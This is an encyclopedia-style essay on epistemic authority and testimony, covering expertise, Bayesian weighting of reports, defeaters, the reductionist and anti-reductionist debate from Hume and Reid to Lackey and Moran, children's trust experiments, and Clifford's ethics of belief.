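# Epistemic authority and believing on others' word

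## What it means to believe something because someone said it

Epistemic authority is a topic in social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for what they know. In the central case, one person believes something because another person, who seems to be in a better position to know, has said so. Philosophers disagree about when this is reasonable and how far it should go.

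People believe things on others' word many times in an ordinary day. A woman renewing her passport writes down her date of birth. She cannot remember being born, and she has the date from her parents and from a certificate that a clerk filled in on somebody else's word. At noon her doctor tells her that a blood test shows an iron deficiency. She has not seen the result and could not interpret it if she had. In the evening she believes a radio report that a river has flooded a town three hundred miles away. She is not unusually credulous. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, adds the identity of one's biological parents and the roundness of the earth as examples. He includes scientists, since even a chemist running her own experiment trusts the labels on the bottles.

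### Testimony and deference

Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement, in or out of court, spoken or written, that someone offers as true and that a hearer may believe because someone said it. You can also believe what someone tells you for other reasons. If a man whispers hoarsely that he has lost his voice, you believe it because of how he sounds, and you would have believed it whatever he had whispered. A pupil who follows her teacher's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees no longer relies on his word, even though she first heard the claim from him.

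Some definitions of testimony are narrower. C. A. J. Coady, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence for what the speaker states, the speaker is competent to state it truly, and the hearers need evidence on an unsettled question. Critics give the example of a man, known to be hopeless on the subject, who tells you that humans spontaneously combust all the time. His statement isn't evidence of anything, yet he still seems to have testified, though badly. The broad definition handles this case better because it leaves open whether testimony deserves belief.

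People can also learn from testimony that wasn't meant for them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a speaker reasonably intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker's words to convey. If your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and a stranger overhears, the stranger learns it from your friend's words even though your friend didn't tell the stranger anything.

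Deference is adopting a belief because another person holds it. It often follows testimony, but you can also defer to someone who has said nothing, as when you see a mountain guide turn back and conclude that the pass is unsafe. And you can hear testimony without deferring, if you treat it as one consideration and reach your own view. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* distinguishes giving an expert's word a good deal of weight from setting your own judgment aside and believing whatever the expert says. Philosophers call the second policy preemption, because the authority's belief replaces your own reasons. On the rival total evidence view, the authority's belief is added to those reasons as a strong one among them.

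### Experts and authorities

Suppose two people tell you that the plant by the path is Pacific poison oak. Suneet lives nearby and knows a little about plants. Margae has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this species. You might learn what the plant is from either of them, but your belief seems better supported if it comes from Margae. She is an expert, someone far better informed in a domain than most people. Christoph Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes a stricter definition by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which an expert has more true beliefs about the domain than most people, has fewer false ones, and has a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. The last condition excludes someone who knows only two facts about a subject but still knows more than most people.

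In practice, people identify experts by their titles and posts. Worsnip sees a dilemma in this. If "expert" means someone with the public standing of an expert, experts are easy to identify, but some will be ill-informed, biased or lying. If it means someone with a reliable record of being right, experts deserve a hearing almost by definition, but a layperson can hardly check that record without already knowing the answers. Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people with the public standing of experts as experts unless there is strong reason to think them unreliable.

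An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than you to get the truth in some domain, and so a possible guide to what you should believe there. Unlike expertise, which depends on how someone compares with people in general, authority is a relation between two particular people. Jäger defines someone as an authority for you in a domain, at a time and with respect to some epistemic good, if you correctly believe that they are in a substantially better position than you to obtain that good.

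On this definition, authority is *for you* because it varies with the hearer. Most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, but not for neighbours who know as much algebra as they do. Authority holds *in a domain* because a virologist whose word you take on infections is not thereby an authority for you on plumbing. It holds *at a time* because people can lose their competence. If a doctor whose advice has always been sane tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, she has stopped being your authority on medicine.

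The *epistemic good* is whatever the authority is ahead of you in getting. It may be true belief, knowledge or understanding, which means grasping why something is so rather than knowing that it is so. Someone can help you gain understanding without giving you knowledge. A teacher like Plato's Socrates, for example, may claim to know no answers and still help a student see how the arguments on a question fit together. Jäger counts such a teacher as an authority too.

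Jäger says *substantially* because small gaps do not count. If one person is right 80% of the time and you are right 78% of the time, you would not normally treat that person as your authority. He fixes no threshold, and says the right gap depends on the domain, the goal and the stakes. The gap can also be too large, since a specialist who speaks only in technical vocabulary may be of little use to a beginner. He therefore adds a version of the definition on which an authority must also be able and willing to help you towards what you want to know.

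The last and most contentious part of the definition is *believe truly*. If truth were not required, a charlatan would be an authority for everyone he fooled. The belief requirement rules out specialists you have never heard of, who would otherwise count as your authorities though you could make no use of them. But the definition also implies that a man who follows a quack is following no authority at all, even though his situation may feel to him exactly like that of a man who follows a good doctor. Jäger grants that the definition gives no practical help to people who pick the wrong guides.

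Most telling involves a humbler kind of authority. A friend who phones from another continent to say that the sun is shining there has no expertise in weather but can see out the window. Still, as the philosopher Michael Welbourne observed, anyone who tells another person something claims a little authority, and a listener who believes it defers a little to the speaker.

### How far one report should move a belief

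A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers express as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* surveys the field that studies how credences ought to behave, including how they ought to change with the evidence. If belief is all or nothing, you can disagree with a speaker by thinking the claim false or by withholding judgment, but if belief comes in degrees, you disagree whenever your credence differs from the speaker's.

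Take a speaker who says "yes" in 90% of the cases where a claim is true and in 10% of the cases where it is false. Write *p* for your credence before she speaks, which is your prior. After she says "yes", your credence should be

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

The top line is the chance that the claim is true and she says "yes". The bottom line is the chance that she says "yes", rightly or wrongly.

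If your prior was 50%, her "yes" should raise your credence to 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. If it was 1%, her "yes" should raise it to 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8.3%. Among a thousand claims with a 1% prior, ten are true, and she says "yes" to nine of those. The other 990 are false, and she says "yes" to 99 of them. Only nine of her 108 "yes" answers are correct, so a speaker whom most people would call 90% reliable is wrong eleven times in twelve when she affirms something this improbable. Her answer is still quite informative, since it raises your credence more than eightfold.

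How much a speaker's "yes" should change your mind depends on the ratio between the two percentages. A speaker who said "yes" in 90% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones would give you no reason to change your mind. Hearing the same thing from a second speaker doesn't help much either, unless the two are at least partly independent. If a second speaker, as reliable as the first and wholly independent of her, also says "yes", the 8.3% rises to 45%, but it stays at 8.3% if he is only repeating what she told him.

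### Believing and acting

A credence of 8.3% is far too low for belief but may be high enough for action. Suppose that ignoring a true warning would be a hundred times as bad for you as heeding a false one. Then heeding the warning is the better choice at any credence above roughly 1%. At 8.3%, you should heed it without much hesitation, even though you think it is probably false. People do this when they insure a house or go for a second test. "Should I believe her?" and "Should I do as she says?" can therefore have different answers, and an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

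Someone can also follow an instruction without accepting the view behind it. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński about his days as a trainee pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said that 5,500 feet was enough and named a different course. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and set off without replying. Bocheński eventually followed. He could have done so while still convinced that his own plan was better.

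Philosophers distinguish practical authority, which bears on what people do, from theoretical authority, which bears on what they think. Epistemic authority is theoretical. Jäger reports Benjamin McMyler's point that you can obey a commander without trusting that the command is right, but you cannot believe an authority without trusting that what they say is true. You can follow a fire officer's order to leave a building, but you cannot simply carry out an order to believe that it is burning. The same person often has both kinds of authority, and the officer has the power to give orders partly because she knows more about fires.

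### Defeaters and higher-order evidence

A defeater is information that removes a person's justification for a belief when they learn it. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes.

A rebutting defeater gives you reason to think that a belief is false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) describes a case that fits, in which you take a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar", find that your coffee tastes foul, and realise that the bowl holds salt. The label is a piece of testimony, and the taste gives you reason to think it is false.

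An undercutting defeater removes the support your grounds gave your conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, the wall may still be red, but its looking red no longer gives you reason to believe it is. Learning that the owner's brother wrote a glowing restaurant review works the same way.

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye imagines a detective who rationally concludes from fingerprints and witnesses that John is the murderer. Someone then reminds him that he has not slept for days, and he knows that sleeplessness makes people worse at assessing evidence. Should he be less sure that it was John?

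The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains how the detective's case differs from that of the red lamp. Someone who learns about the lamp can still say that she responded sensibly to what she saw, but the detective has to wonder whether the fingerprints ever pointed to John. His tiredness would have given him the same reason to doubt his conclusion whichever suspect he had settled on, and it gives a well-rested colleague who reaches that conclusion from the same file no reason to doubt it.

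Many philosophers think the detective should lower his confidence, because staying confident looks reckless. Others reply that his lack of sleep has nothing to do with who committed the murder, and that the fingerprints support his conclusion as strongly as before. The first group must explain why he should set aside evidence that is still good, and the second must explain how it makes sense for him to be sure of something while suspecting that his reasons for it are poor. The case is much less puzzling for a listener. If the detective tells you that John did it and you then learn how long he has been awake, you clearly have less reason to take his word.

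A detective who doubts a conclusion he reached while tired can't settle the doubt by rereading the file that same night, because he would be reading it with the same tired mind. Everyone is in a milder version of his position, since nobody can prove their own faculties and judgment sound without using them. Relying on them anyway is called epistemic self-trust.

### Four questions

Disputes about believing on others' word center on four questions. One is what entitles us to believe what we hear. Reductionists say you need grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, and those grounds can't all be more testimony. Anti-reductionists say you may believe what people tell you unless you have a reason not to.

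A second question is what should happen to your own reasons once you learn what an authority thinks. Preemption and the total evidence view give different answers. A third question is what you lose by deferring. You can end up with a true belief on good authority and still be worse off than if you had worked the matter out, because you may lack understanding or have given up some intellectual autonomy, which means governing your own thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy requires reaching conclusions without deferring.

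The fourth is what speakers and hearers owe each other. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) focuses on believing the speaker, as distinct from believing the statement. A person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and on this view your reason to believe it is unlike ordinary evidence such as a fingerprint. That responsibility matters more when the listener can't check the claim, as with the public warnings about AI in 2026. If telling is a way of giving one's word, a hearer who demands independent proof may be refusing something the speaker had a right to expect.

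## A stranger's directions: do we need grounds for believing what we are told?

A traveller gets off a train in a country she has never visited and asks a man on the pavement where her hotel is. He tells her it is three blocks down the road. She believes him, walks there and finds it. Most people would say she did nothing foolish, and many would say she knew where the hotel was before she saw it. Yet she knew next to nothing about the man, who might have been a visitor himself or playing a joke. Her arrival showed that her belief was true, but when she set off she already had whatever gave her a right to believe it.

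Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, points out that philosophers seldom argue about whether people can learn from what others tell them. Reductionists and anti-reductionists mostly agree that people can, and argue about how and when.

### Hume and Reid

In "Of Miracles", a section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that experience gives us the right to believe what we are told. He thought nobody can work out by reasoning alone that one thing goes with another. We learn that fire burns by repeatedly finding fire and burning together, and we learn in the same way that reports usually match the facts. Our confidence in a witness, he wrote, comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". We have found that people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught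 lying. Had we found otherwise, we would trust nobody's word.

On this account, trust should rise and fall with experience. Hume says a careful hearer becomes suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently. The hearer's experience of the world also counts against a report of something strange, which is why a reliable "yes" left an improbable claim at a probability of 8.3% in the opening section's calculation. Hume thought an Indian prince who had never experienced frost reasoned well when he refused to believe the first reports of it, although they were true. Hume's arithmetic was crude. He told the reasoner to subtract the contrary cases from the favourable ones, which, taken literally, gives the same score to a witness with a hundred true reports and fifty false ones as to a witness with fifty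 true reports and no false ones.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that people trust one another before they have any such experience. In a text reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that God has planted two complementary tendencies in human nature. The principle of veracity is the tendency to speak the truth unless something tempts us not to. Reid writes of even the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". The principle of credulity is the tendency to believe what others tell us.

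Reid defends the principle of credulity mainly by pointing to children. If trust grew out of reasoning and experience, small children would believe almost nothing, and the oldest and shrewdest people would trust the most. In fact trust is strongest in childhood, and experience limits it. Children also could not learn to speak without trust. A child has to assume that people who used a sound for a thing yesterday will use it for the same thing tomorrow. No one could reassure her with a promise, because she would have to understand the promise first.

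The fact that children trust by instinct shows where trust comes from, but not whether it is justified. Hume could accept it and say that children earn the right to trust later, as experience bears them out. Reid answers by comparing trust with inference from past cases. When Hume makes such an inference, he assumes that the future will resemble the past, which he himself held that no reasoning proves. Reid thought that people rely on this assumption by instinct. If one unproved instinct is good enough to build science on, a reductionist needs some reason to refuse the other. Reid himself noticed that the comparison is weakest when it comes to lying. We may misread nature, he says, but it never lies to us, and people sometimes do.

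### Could anyone check enough?

C. A. J. Coady asked whose observation Hume meant when he wrote of "our" observation. If Hume meant humankind's, the traveller knows of nearly all of it only because someone has told her, so she is using testimony to justify trusting testimony. If he meant her own, she has observed too little. She has perhaps compared several hundred reports with the facts, most of them about shops, weather and the whereabouts of friends, but has never confirmed one about the Roman empire or the function of the pancreas.

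She can't easily get help with the checking either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the problem, she might ask Bill whether Alice was right, but then she needs to know that Bill is reliable, so she asks Carly. Sooner or later she comes back to Alice or runs out of people. This is a problem for global reductionism, the view that a hearer needs grounds for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. If both this view and Coady's claim about checking are correct, hardly anyone has ever had a right to believe anything on another person's word.

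A global reductionist can reply that she only needs to check a sample of reports. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist herself, objected that a sample is a guide only to things of the same kind, and reports are not all of one kind. Your friends are very reliable about which music they like but may be hopeless about politics, so a single figure for the reliability of testimony would be of little use even if you had one.

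Anti-reductionists conclude that the hearer never needed the evidence. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they typically argue for this a priori, without appeal to experience. Tyler Burge did so in 1993 with his Acceptance Principle, under which you may accept as true anything that someone presents as true and that you can understand, unless you have stronger reasons not to. Burge reasons that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational mind, and that a rational mind is a source of truth unless something interferes. The traveller understood the man and had no reason to doubt him, so on Burge's principle she could believe him without further evidence.

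The principle still allows for defeaters. If the man had been giggling, or a street sign had pointed the other way, she would have lost her right to believe him. Some anti-reductionists add that a hearer must be alert enough to notice such warnings if they were there. This brings their view much closer to reductionism, but a hearer who watches for trouble and finds none still has no positive evidence that the speaker is reliable.

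### Watching one speaker at a time

Fricker defends local reductionism, the view that you need grounds for trusting this particular speaker on this subject and on this occasion. You can get those grounds by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence, much as Hume advised, and by drawing on what you know of the speaker. If a friend tells you he has a new puppy, you may remember that the last time he told you this, you visited and saw the puppy. You don't need a view about testimony in general, so Coady's regress doesn't arise.

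The traveller is a harder case for local reductionists, because she knows nothing of the man's record. She can't say whether he is honest, and she has no idea how people in that town treat foreigners. Kenyon replies on the reductionists' behalf that a hearer who knows little about the speaker may know plenty about the situation. The question was easy, the man was on foot in the neighbourhood, he answered without hesitating, and he had nothing to gain by sending her the wrong way. Lipton and others add that a hearer can ask what would best explain the speaker's words. The man probably said "three blocks down the road" because he knows the street, since that explains his answer better than a wish to mislead her.

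This is a good account of why the traveller's belief was sensible. It is less clear whether it meets the reductionists' own condition that her grounds must not ultimately rest on testimony. She believes that strangers seldom lie about hotels and that people on foot tend to know the area. She has learnt some of this by asking the way herself, but she must have picked up some of it from parents, guidebooks and other travellers, and she could not now separate the two.

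Young children pose a difficulty for reductionism. A three-year-old whose mother tells her that the stove is hot, or that whales live in the sea, seems entitled to believe it. But she is too young to have checked many of her mother's statements, and she could not say what makes a speaker reliable. If reductionism implies that she learns nothing from her parents, most philosophers would give up reductionism.

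Fricker replies that adults need grounds for trusting a speaker, but children in the developmental phase do not, and may believe what they hear as long as they have no reason against it. This exemption creates a difficulty for the theory. An adult judges strangers by her idea of what people are like, which grew out of beliefs she took on trust as a child. If those beliefs had no support apart from testimony then, it is hard to see how her judgments can be independent of testimony now. A reductionist can say that she has since tested her childhood beliefs against years of experience and dropped the bad ones. That is plausible for beliefs about hot stoves, but much less so for beliefs about whales, which most people have little chance to check for themselves.

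### An alien notebook and a teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey thinks each side is right about half of the exchange. In one of her cases, you are walking home when aliens from another planet drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and according to the entries, hungry tigers have eaten some of the writers' friends. You have no evidence that this is false, but you don't know whether aliens keep honest diaries or write fiction, or whether their words mean what ours do. Believing the notebook would be irrational, so a hearer needs more than the absence of doubts.

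An anti-reductionist may answer that the strangeness of the episode is itself a defeater. Reid could add that he only ever claimed a natural fit between human speakers and human hearers. But Reid's answer concedes something to reductionists. The main difference between the notebook and the man on the pavement is how much you know about the kind of creature that produced the message. If that difference decides whether you should believe it, then the traveller's justification also rested partly on ordinary knowledge of human beings, although she never thought about it. Fricker discusses a less exotic example, an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Anti-reductionists have to say either that we may believe the blogger, which seems careless, or that we have picked up general reasons for caution about blogs.

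Lackey's other case concerns the speaker. Many philosophers have held that you can learn something from a person's testimony only if that person knows it. They compare testimony with memory, because you can't remember today what you never knew. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher, Stella, who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them because of her religious commitments. She still teaches her class of nine- and ten-year-olds that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know it, though Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of what a speaker states matters more than what the speaker believes.

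The teacher's case also makes it harder to accept Burge's view that a hearer takes over whatever justification the speaker has. A story about two detectives raises the same problem. One has excellent evidence that Steph, acting alone, stole the curry from a restaurant, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth, acting alone, stole it. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem to have good reason to believe them. But if you had inherited their evidence, that evidence would point to two different culprits, and taken together it would not support the belief that there was only one.

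The notebook and teacher cases together lead Lackey to require something of both parties. The speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter, and the hearer must have some grounds that do not come from testimony. Those grounds need only be good enough to make trusting the speaker not irrational, because the belief's justification no longer depends on them alone. The traveller's grounds easily meet this lower standard, so her belief was justified if the man knew the street. If he was guessing and happened to be right, her belief was true by luck but not justified.

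Lackey's account fits the easy cases better than its rivals do, and it explains what goes wrong with a man so infatuated with a friend that he would believe anything the friend told him. When the friend truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, the man gets a true belief from someone who knows, but he would have believed it just as firmly if the friend had obviously been joking. However, requiring "some" ground leaves unclear how much is needed for trust not to be irrational, and whether a three-year-old has that much. Lackey thinks that small children can meet so modest a requirement, but whether they do is partly a question for psychologists.

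### Giving one's word

Everyone so far has treated a speaker as a source that a hearer may or may not rely on. Richard Moran thinks this leaves out the main thing, which is that a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she tells you. On the assurance view, when the man said "three blocks", he offered the traveller a guarantee, which is at least part of what justified her belief.

Defenders of the assurance view argue that an assurance cannot be evidence. A fingerprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it, but an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker meant it to. The philosopher Edward Hinchman defines telling along these lines. The speaker intends you to gain a reason to believe, to recognise that intention, and to gain the reason by recognising it.

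Moran also observes that people feel let down when someone tells them a falsehood. This would be hard to explain if testimony were only evidence, since nobody feels betrayed by a misleading footprint. Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, grants that telling is a social practice with its own norms but denies that those norms justify belief on their own. On his view, we notice, often without thinking about it, how firmly a speaker vouches for what she says, and this is further evidence about whether she is right. Believing a person who has been to the Great Wall is therefore much like trusting a thermometer.

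Lackey's objection goes back to the eavesdropper who hears your friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open. Suppose she knows as much about your friend as you do and judges speakers equally well. Your friend has assured only you, yet the eavesdropper's belief seems as good as yours. A defender of Moran can say that only you have a right to complain to your friend if the shop turns out to be closed. That is true, but this right does not make the shop any more likely to be open. The assurance view seems to explain what speakers owe hearers better than it explains why hearers are justified.

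The view also has trouble accounting for children. To recognise that a speaker intends her to recognise an intention, a child must think about what other people think about other people's thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, most children can't do this until they are five or six, and people with autism acquire the ability much later, if at all. Yet younger children and people with autism learn from what their parents tell them.

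### What young children do with an unreliable speaker

Psychologists have tested what children do when a speaker proves unreliable. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris had two people teach three- and four-year-olds words for unfamiliar objects, after one had named things correctly and the other wrongly. Children who could say which person was unreliable preferred the other one's words. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris ran three experiments with 119 children. Four-year-olds favoured an accurate speaker over an inaccurate one, and three-year-olds did not, but both ages favoured a speaker who knew the names of things over one who admitted not knowing them.

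In these studies one speaker was always right and the other always wrong or ignorant, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) varied how often each speaker was right. Forty-one children watched films in which a man put an object on a table between two women in different coloured shirts and asked each of them what it was. The first four objects were familiar, such as a ball or a shoe, and a woman who answered wrongly might call the ball a cookie. The next four were objects that few children could name, such as a toilet flapper, and the women gave conflicting invented names for them, such as "fep" and "riff". The experimenter asked the child which name was right. The table shows how often children chose the name the more accurate woman had given, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

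| Past accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

When two women differed in accuracy, four-year-olds preferred the more accurate one in every comparison. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the women had made no mistakes. If both had erred, the younger children chose at random, even when one woman had been right three times out of four and the other never. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds mistrust anyone who has made a single error, while four-year-olds keep track of how often each speaker is wrong.

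Four-year-olds might still have managed with two simple rules, trusting whoever was always right and distrusting whoever was always wrong. In a second experiment, with 57 children, the researchers therefore included two women, one right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so that neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still tended to accept the names the more accurate woman gave, though they showed no preference when choosing whom to ask. Three-year-olds could say which woman had been better at answering, but this made no reliable difference to whom they asked or believed.

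The younger children's behaviour looks a lot like the anti-reductionists' rule that you may believe a speaker until you have a reason not to. The older children are closer to Hume, who would have them count how often a speaker has been right. But in every trial the children had to choose between two speakers. A child who prefers one speaker to the other may have started out trusting both, or neither, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

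In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal and colleagues hid a sticker from three-year-olds. Some children then heard an adult name the wrong hiding place, and others saw her put an arrow on it. All of them looked in the wrong place at first. Those who had seen the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who had heard the false statement went on believing it. This is good evidence that children start with something like Reid's principle of credulity, and that it is specific to speech.

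The films also gave a small sign of how far credulity can go. On one trial in the first experiment, both women misnamed a familiar object, and seven of the children accepted one of the wrong names even though they could see the object. They mostly sided with the woman who had been accurate until then.

The same experiments count against the assurance view as an account of children. Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether each child understood that another person could hold a false belief, using a crayon box with birthday candles inside. Eighteen children got every question on this test wrong, typically saying that someone who had never looked inside would expect candles. These children still averaged 19.67 out of 30 across all the questions about the two speakers, where guessing would give 15. They could tell whom to rely on before they understood much about what the speaker was thinking.

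### Vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues gave a general account of such abilities in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), arguing that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether a speaker is competent and means well, and others assess whether a claim fits with what the hearer already believes. Their argument is partly evolutionary. Communication can last only if it benefits both sides on the whole, and if speakers had regularly fooled their hearers, the hearers would have stopped listening. Vigilance can be almost effortless, as when pedestrians in a crowd trust one another not to collide but still notice a man looking at his phone.

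If this is right, Fricker asks for nothing extraordinary, because people already monitor speakers routinely. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber think the evidence from social psychology counts against this, since it suggests that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false. If a right to believe depended on good monitoring, we would have far fewer justified beliefs than we suppose. Michaelian thinks testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are mostly honest. Sperber replied in 2013 that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant, which is close to Hume's remark about shame.

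Both could be right. A traveller who can't tell that a man is lying will still find out in ten minutes that there is no hotel, and can then warn others or confront him. That threat may keep most people truthful. But this check comes after the traveller has believed the man, and Fricker requires hearers to have grounds at the moment of believing. Sperber's reply therefore defends testimony in general better than it defends her view.

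### What the experiments can settle

Some arguments in this dispute include factual claims that experiments can help settle. Experiments have weakened the objection that small children can't have grounds for trusting particular speakers, since four-year-olds plainly have some and three-year-olds have a few. These grounds are limited, because a woman's knowing the word for a shoe is a poor reason to believe her about whales. And the children could tell when she used the wrong word only because they had already learned the right one from other people. Reductionists may answer that picking up a word by watching people use it differs from believing a report. If it doesn't, the children's grounds rest on testimony after all.

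The experiments can't settle whether a hearer needs grounds. Suppose someone proved that no child under three has such grounds. Anti-reductionists would say that reductionism is false, because such children obviously learn from their parents. Fricker would say that her view already exempts them, and a stricter reductionist would say that they hold many true beliefs without justification. All of them could accept the data. Likewise, if adults turn out to be poor at spotting lies, a reductionist may accept the result and conclude that we should believe less of what we hear. The only objection is that the traveller, who did nothing unusual, seems to have known where her hotel was.

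## Clifford's shipowner: can holding a belief be a wrong?

The traveller who believed a stranger about her hotel risked little more than a wasted walk, but sometimes other people's lives depend on what a person believes. In 1877 the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford argued that someone in that position can do wrong simply by believing.

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* opens with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, had flaws from the start and has often needed repairs. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, which makes him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts by telling himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will protect all these families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the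 ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He reached his belief by stifling his doubts when he could have had the ship examined.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. He says the owner is exactly as guilty as before, and the only difference is that nobody finds out. On this view, whether a belief is wrong to hold depends on how the person came by it, not on whether it is true.

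Clifford's verdict that the shipowner is equally guilty whether or not the ship sinks is hard to accept as it stands, because he is responsible for deaths only if it sinks. The verdict is more plausible if it concerns only his decision. In both cases he risked other people's lives on the same evidence, and luck determined the outcome.

In Clifford's other case, some people on an island come to suspect the followers of a certain religion of using unfair means to teach children their doctrines, and even of stealing children from their families. A group of agitators publishes these charges against prominent individuals and tries to ruin them in their professions. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford again changes the ending so that the accused turn out to be guilty, and says the agitators still had no right to believe the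 charges when they made them.

Someone might object that the wrong in both cases lies in what people did. Even if the owner was certain that his ship was sound, he could have had it inspected before risking so many lives. Clifford agrees that he should have, but he thinks the belief is at fault too. Someone who already believes one side of a question, or wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. If the owner had ordered an inspection after persuading himself, he would probably have hired an inspector who would quickly approve the ship.

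### Why credulity harms other people

Clifford's general principle is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Basu's survey *The Ethics of Belief* (2023), which shares its title with Clifford's essay, calls this strict evidentialism. Evidentialists think that what you should believe depends on your evidence, and Clifford's version is strict because it allows no exceptions.

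Clifford's reasons all concern the harm that credulity does to others. Beliefs guide action sooner or later, and even an idle one makes a person readier to accept more like it. People also pass their beliefs on, as a villager does in the alehouse or a mother does when she teaches her children. Careless believing also becomes a habit, and Clifford compares it to theft. The victim may never miss the money, but the thief has made himself dishonest, and Clifford thinks a society cannot survive if its members become thieves.

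He adds that credulous hearers make speakers dishonest. If my friends see that I will believe anything comforting, they will stop taking care to tell me the truth. Sperber made a similar point more than a century later, arguing that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant.

Clifford's reasons support a rule about habits better than a rule about every belief. Someone who believes it will rain on Sunday because a friend has a hunch does not become credulous just by doing that. Clifford insists that every belief affects the believer's character, but he doesn't show that the effect is always large enough to matter. Moderate evidentialists accept most of what he says, but allow that some beliefs are so trivial that holding them on thin evidence isn't wrong.

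The principle is also less definite than it sounds. Ichikawa (2024), in *The Ethics of Belief (From a Philosophical Perspective)*, points out that "insufficient" is both vague and loaded. Nobody would dispute that you shouldn't go on a hike with insufficient stamina either. The question is how much evidence is enough, and Clifford tries to answer it for beliefs that rest on other people's word.

### Whose word is good enough

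Clifford imagines a busy man who complains that he has no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge of certain questions. "Then he should have no time to believe", Clifford replies. Taken alone, this would rule out most of what anyone believes. But the second part of the essay, on the weight of authority, allows the busy man to believe a great deal that he has not studied, provided he has reasonable grounds for trusting three things about his informant:

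- *Veracity*: the informant is trying to tell the truth as far as he knows it.
- *Knowledge*: he has had the opportunity to find out the truth about this matter.
- *Judgment*: he has made proper use of that opportunity in reaching his conclusion.

Clifford thinks people usually ask only whether a speaker is lying or only whether he could be mistaken, and accept a good answer to one question without asking the other. His main examples are religious founders. He argues that a prophet's noble character is excellent evidence that he was honest, but no evidence that he was in a position to know what he taught about heaven.

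He also gives less contentious examples. A chemist says that you can make a certain substance by combining others in certain proportions. Clifford, who is no chemist, is entitled to believe him, because a chemist's training encourages care and honesty, the chemist could have done the experiment, and others in the field check such results. But if the same chemist says that an oxygen atom has kept the same weight throughout all time, Clifford is not entitled to believe him, because experiments are approximate and limited and can't show anything so exact and universal.

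An Arctic explorer reports his measurements of the temperature and sea depth at a given latitude and longitude, and the kind of ice he found there. We are justified in believing him, since he was there and his companions can confirm it. An old whaler says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole. We are not justified in believing him, although he may be as honest as the explorer and may have spent more years in the Arctic. Human beings could in principle check his claim, unlike the one about the oxygen atom, but he had no means of checking it himself and must have persuaded himself in some other way.

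In the previous section's dispute, Clifford is mostly a reductionist, because he requires grounds for trust. But he requires less evidence of a speaker's honesty than of his knowledge. He accepts the explorer's honesty "in the absence of any stain upon his veracity", which is close to anti-reductionism. For knowledge, the hearer needs some idea of how the speaker could have found out. This seems sensible, because it is hard to collect evidence of a stranger's honesty, but you can often work out whether he could know what he claims.

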